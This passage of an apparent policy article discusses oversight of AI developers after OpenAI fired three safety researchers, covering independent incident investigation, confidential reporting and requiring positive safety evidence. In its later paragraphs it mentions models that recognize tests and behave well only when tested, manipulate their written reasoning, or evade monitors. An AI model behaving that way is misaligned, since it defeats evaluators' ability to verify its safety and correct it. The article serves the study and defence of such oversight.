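Speaking up may have become harder at OpenAI. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had helped investigate the breach (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust". Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), relaying other outlets, says the dispute concerned confidential information they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organization. The three denied mishandling information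 and wrote that the company's handling of their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the firings could discourage dissent, because colleagues don't know exactly what is allowed. California's whistleblower protections wouldn't settle the matter, since they cover reports to public authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, not to a private safety group. Jan Leike and others who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 could criticize it publicly, but they could no longer object to its decisions from inside.

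### Proposals for stronger checks

According to The Decoder, METR says independent investigators of serious incidents should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They would also ask whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. OpenAI granted some of this in July but put its own fixes out of scope.

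The NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. An AI investigator with the same legal power could question a company's decisions without worrying about being invited back. It would need rare expertise, and strict security because the evidence could help a rival or a criminal. Its definition of an incident would also have to include near misses. Otherwise, it would have had no reason to investigate OpenAI before July.

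Confidential reporting seems well suited to AI in one respect, because developers run millions of agents and even rare faults turn up often enough to study. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar routes. If only five people worked on a test, removing a name from the report would hardly hide who sent it. The system would therefore need a legal ban on retaliation as well as a neutral body to run it.

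The most demanding proposal is to let developers proceed only when they have positive evidence of safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a practical version, in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. One such claim might be that a model has never tried to evade its monitors during internal use. This approach would put the burden of proof on the developer, and a clear claim is easier to test than a promise to reduce risk enough.

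This evidence is hard to get. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 test runs without any misbehavior. If the model recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those, the developer needs about 30,000. If the model recognizes every test, no number of runs is enough. Monitoring a model's written reasoning could help, but Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less, because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or do without it.

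A strict rule could therefore stop development for a long time even if the models were safe, and its supporters would have to accept that. Developers who reject the rule should explain what other evidence would make them stop. Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would pay them and how to keep them independent.
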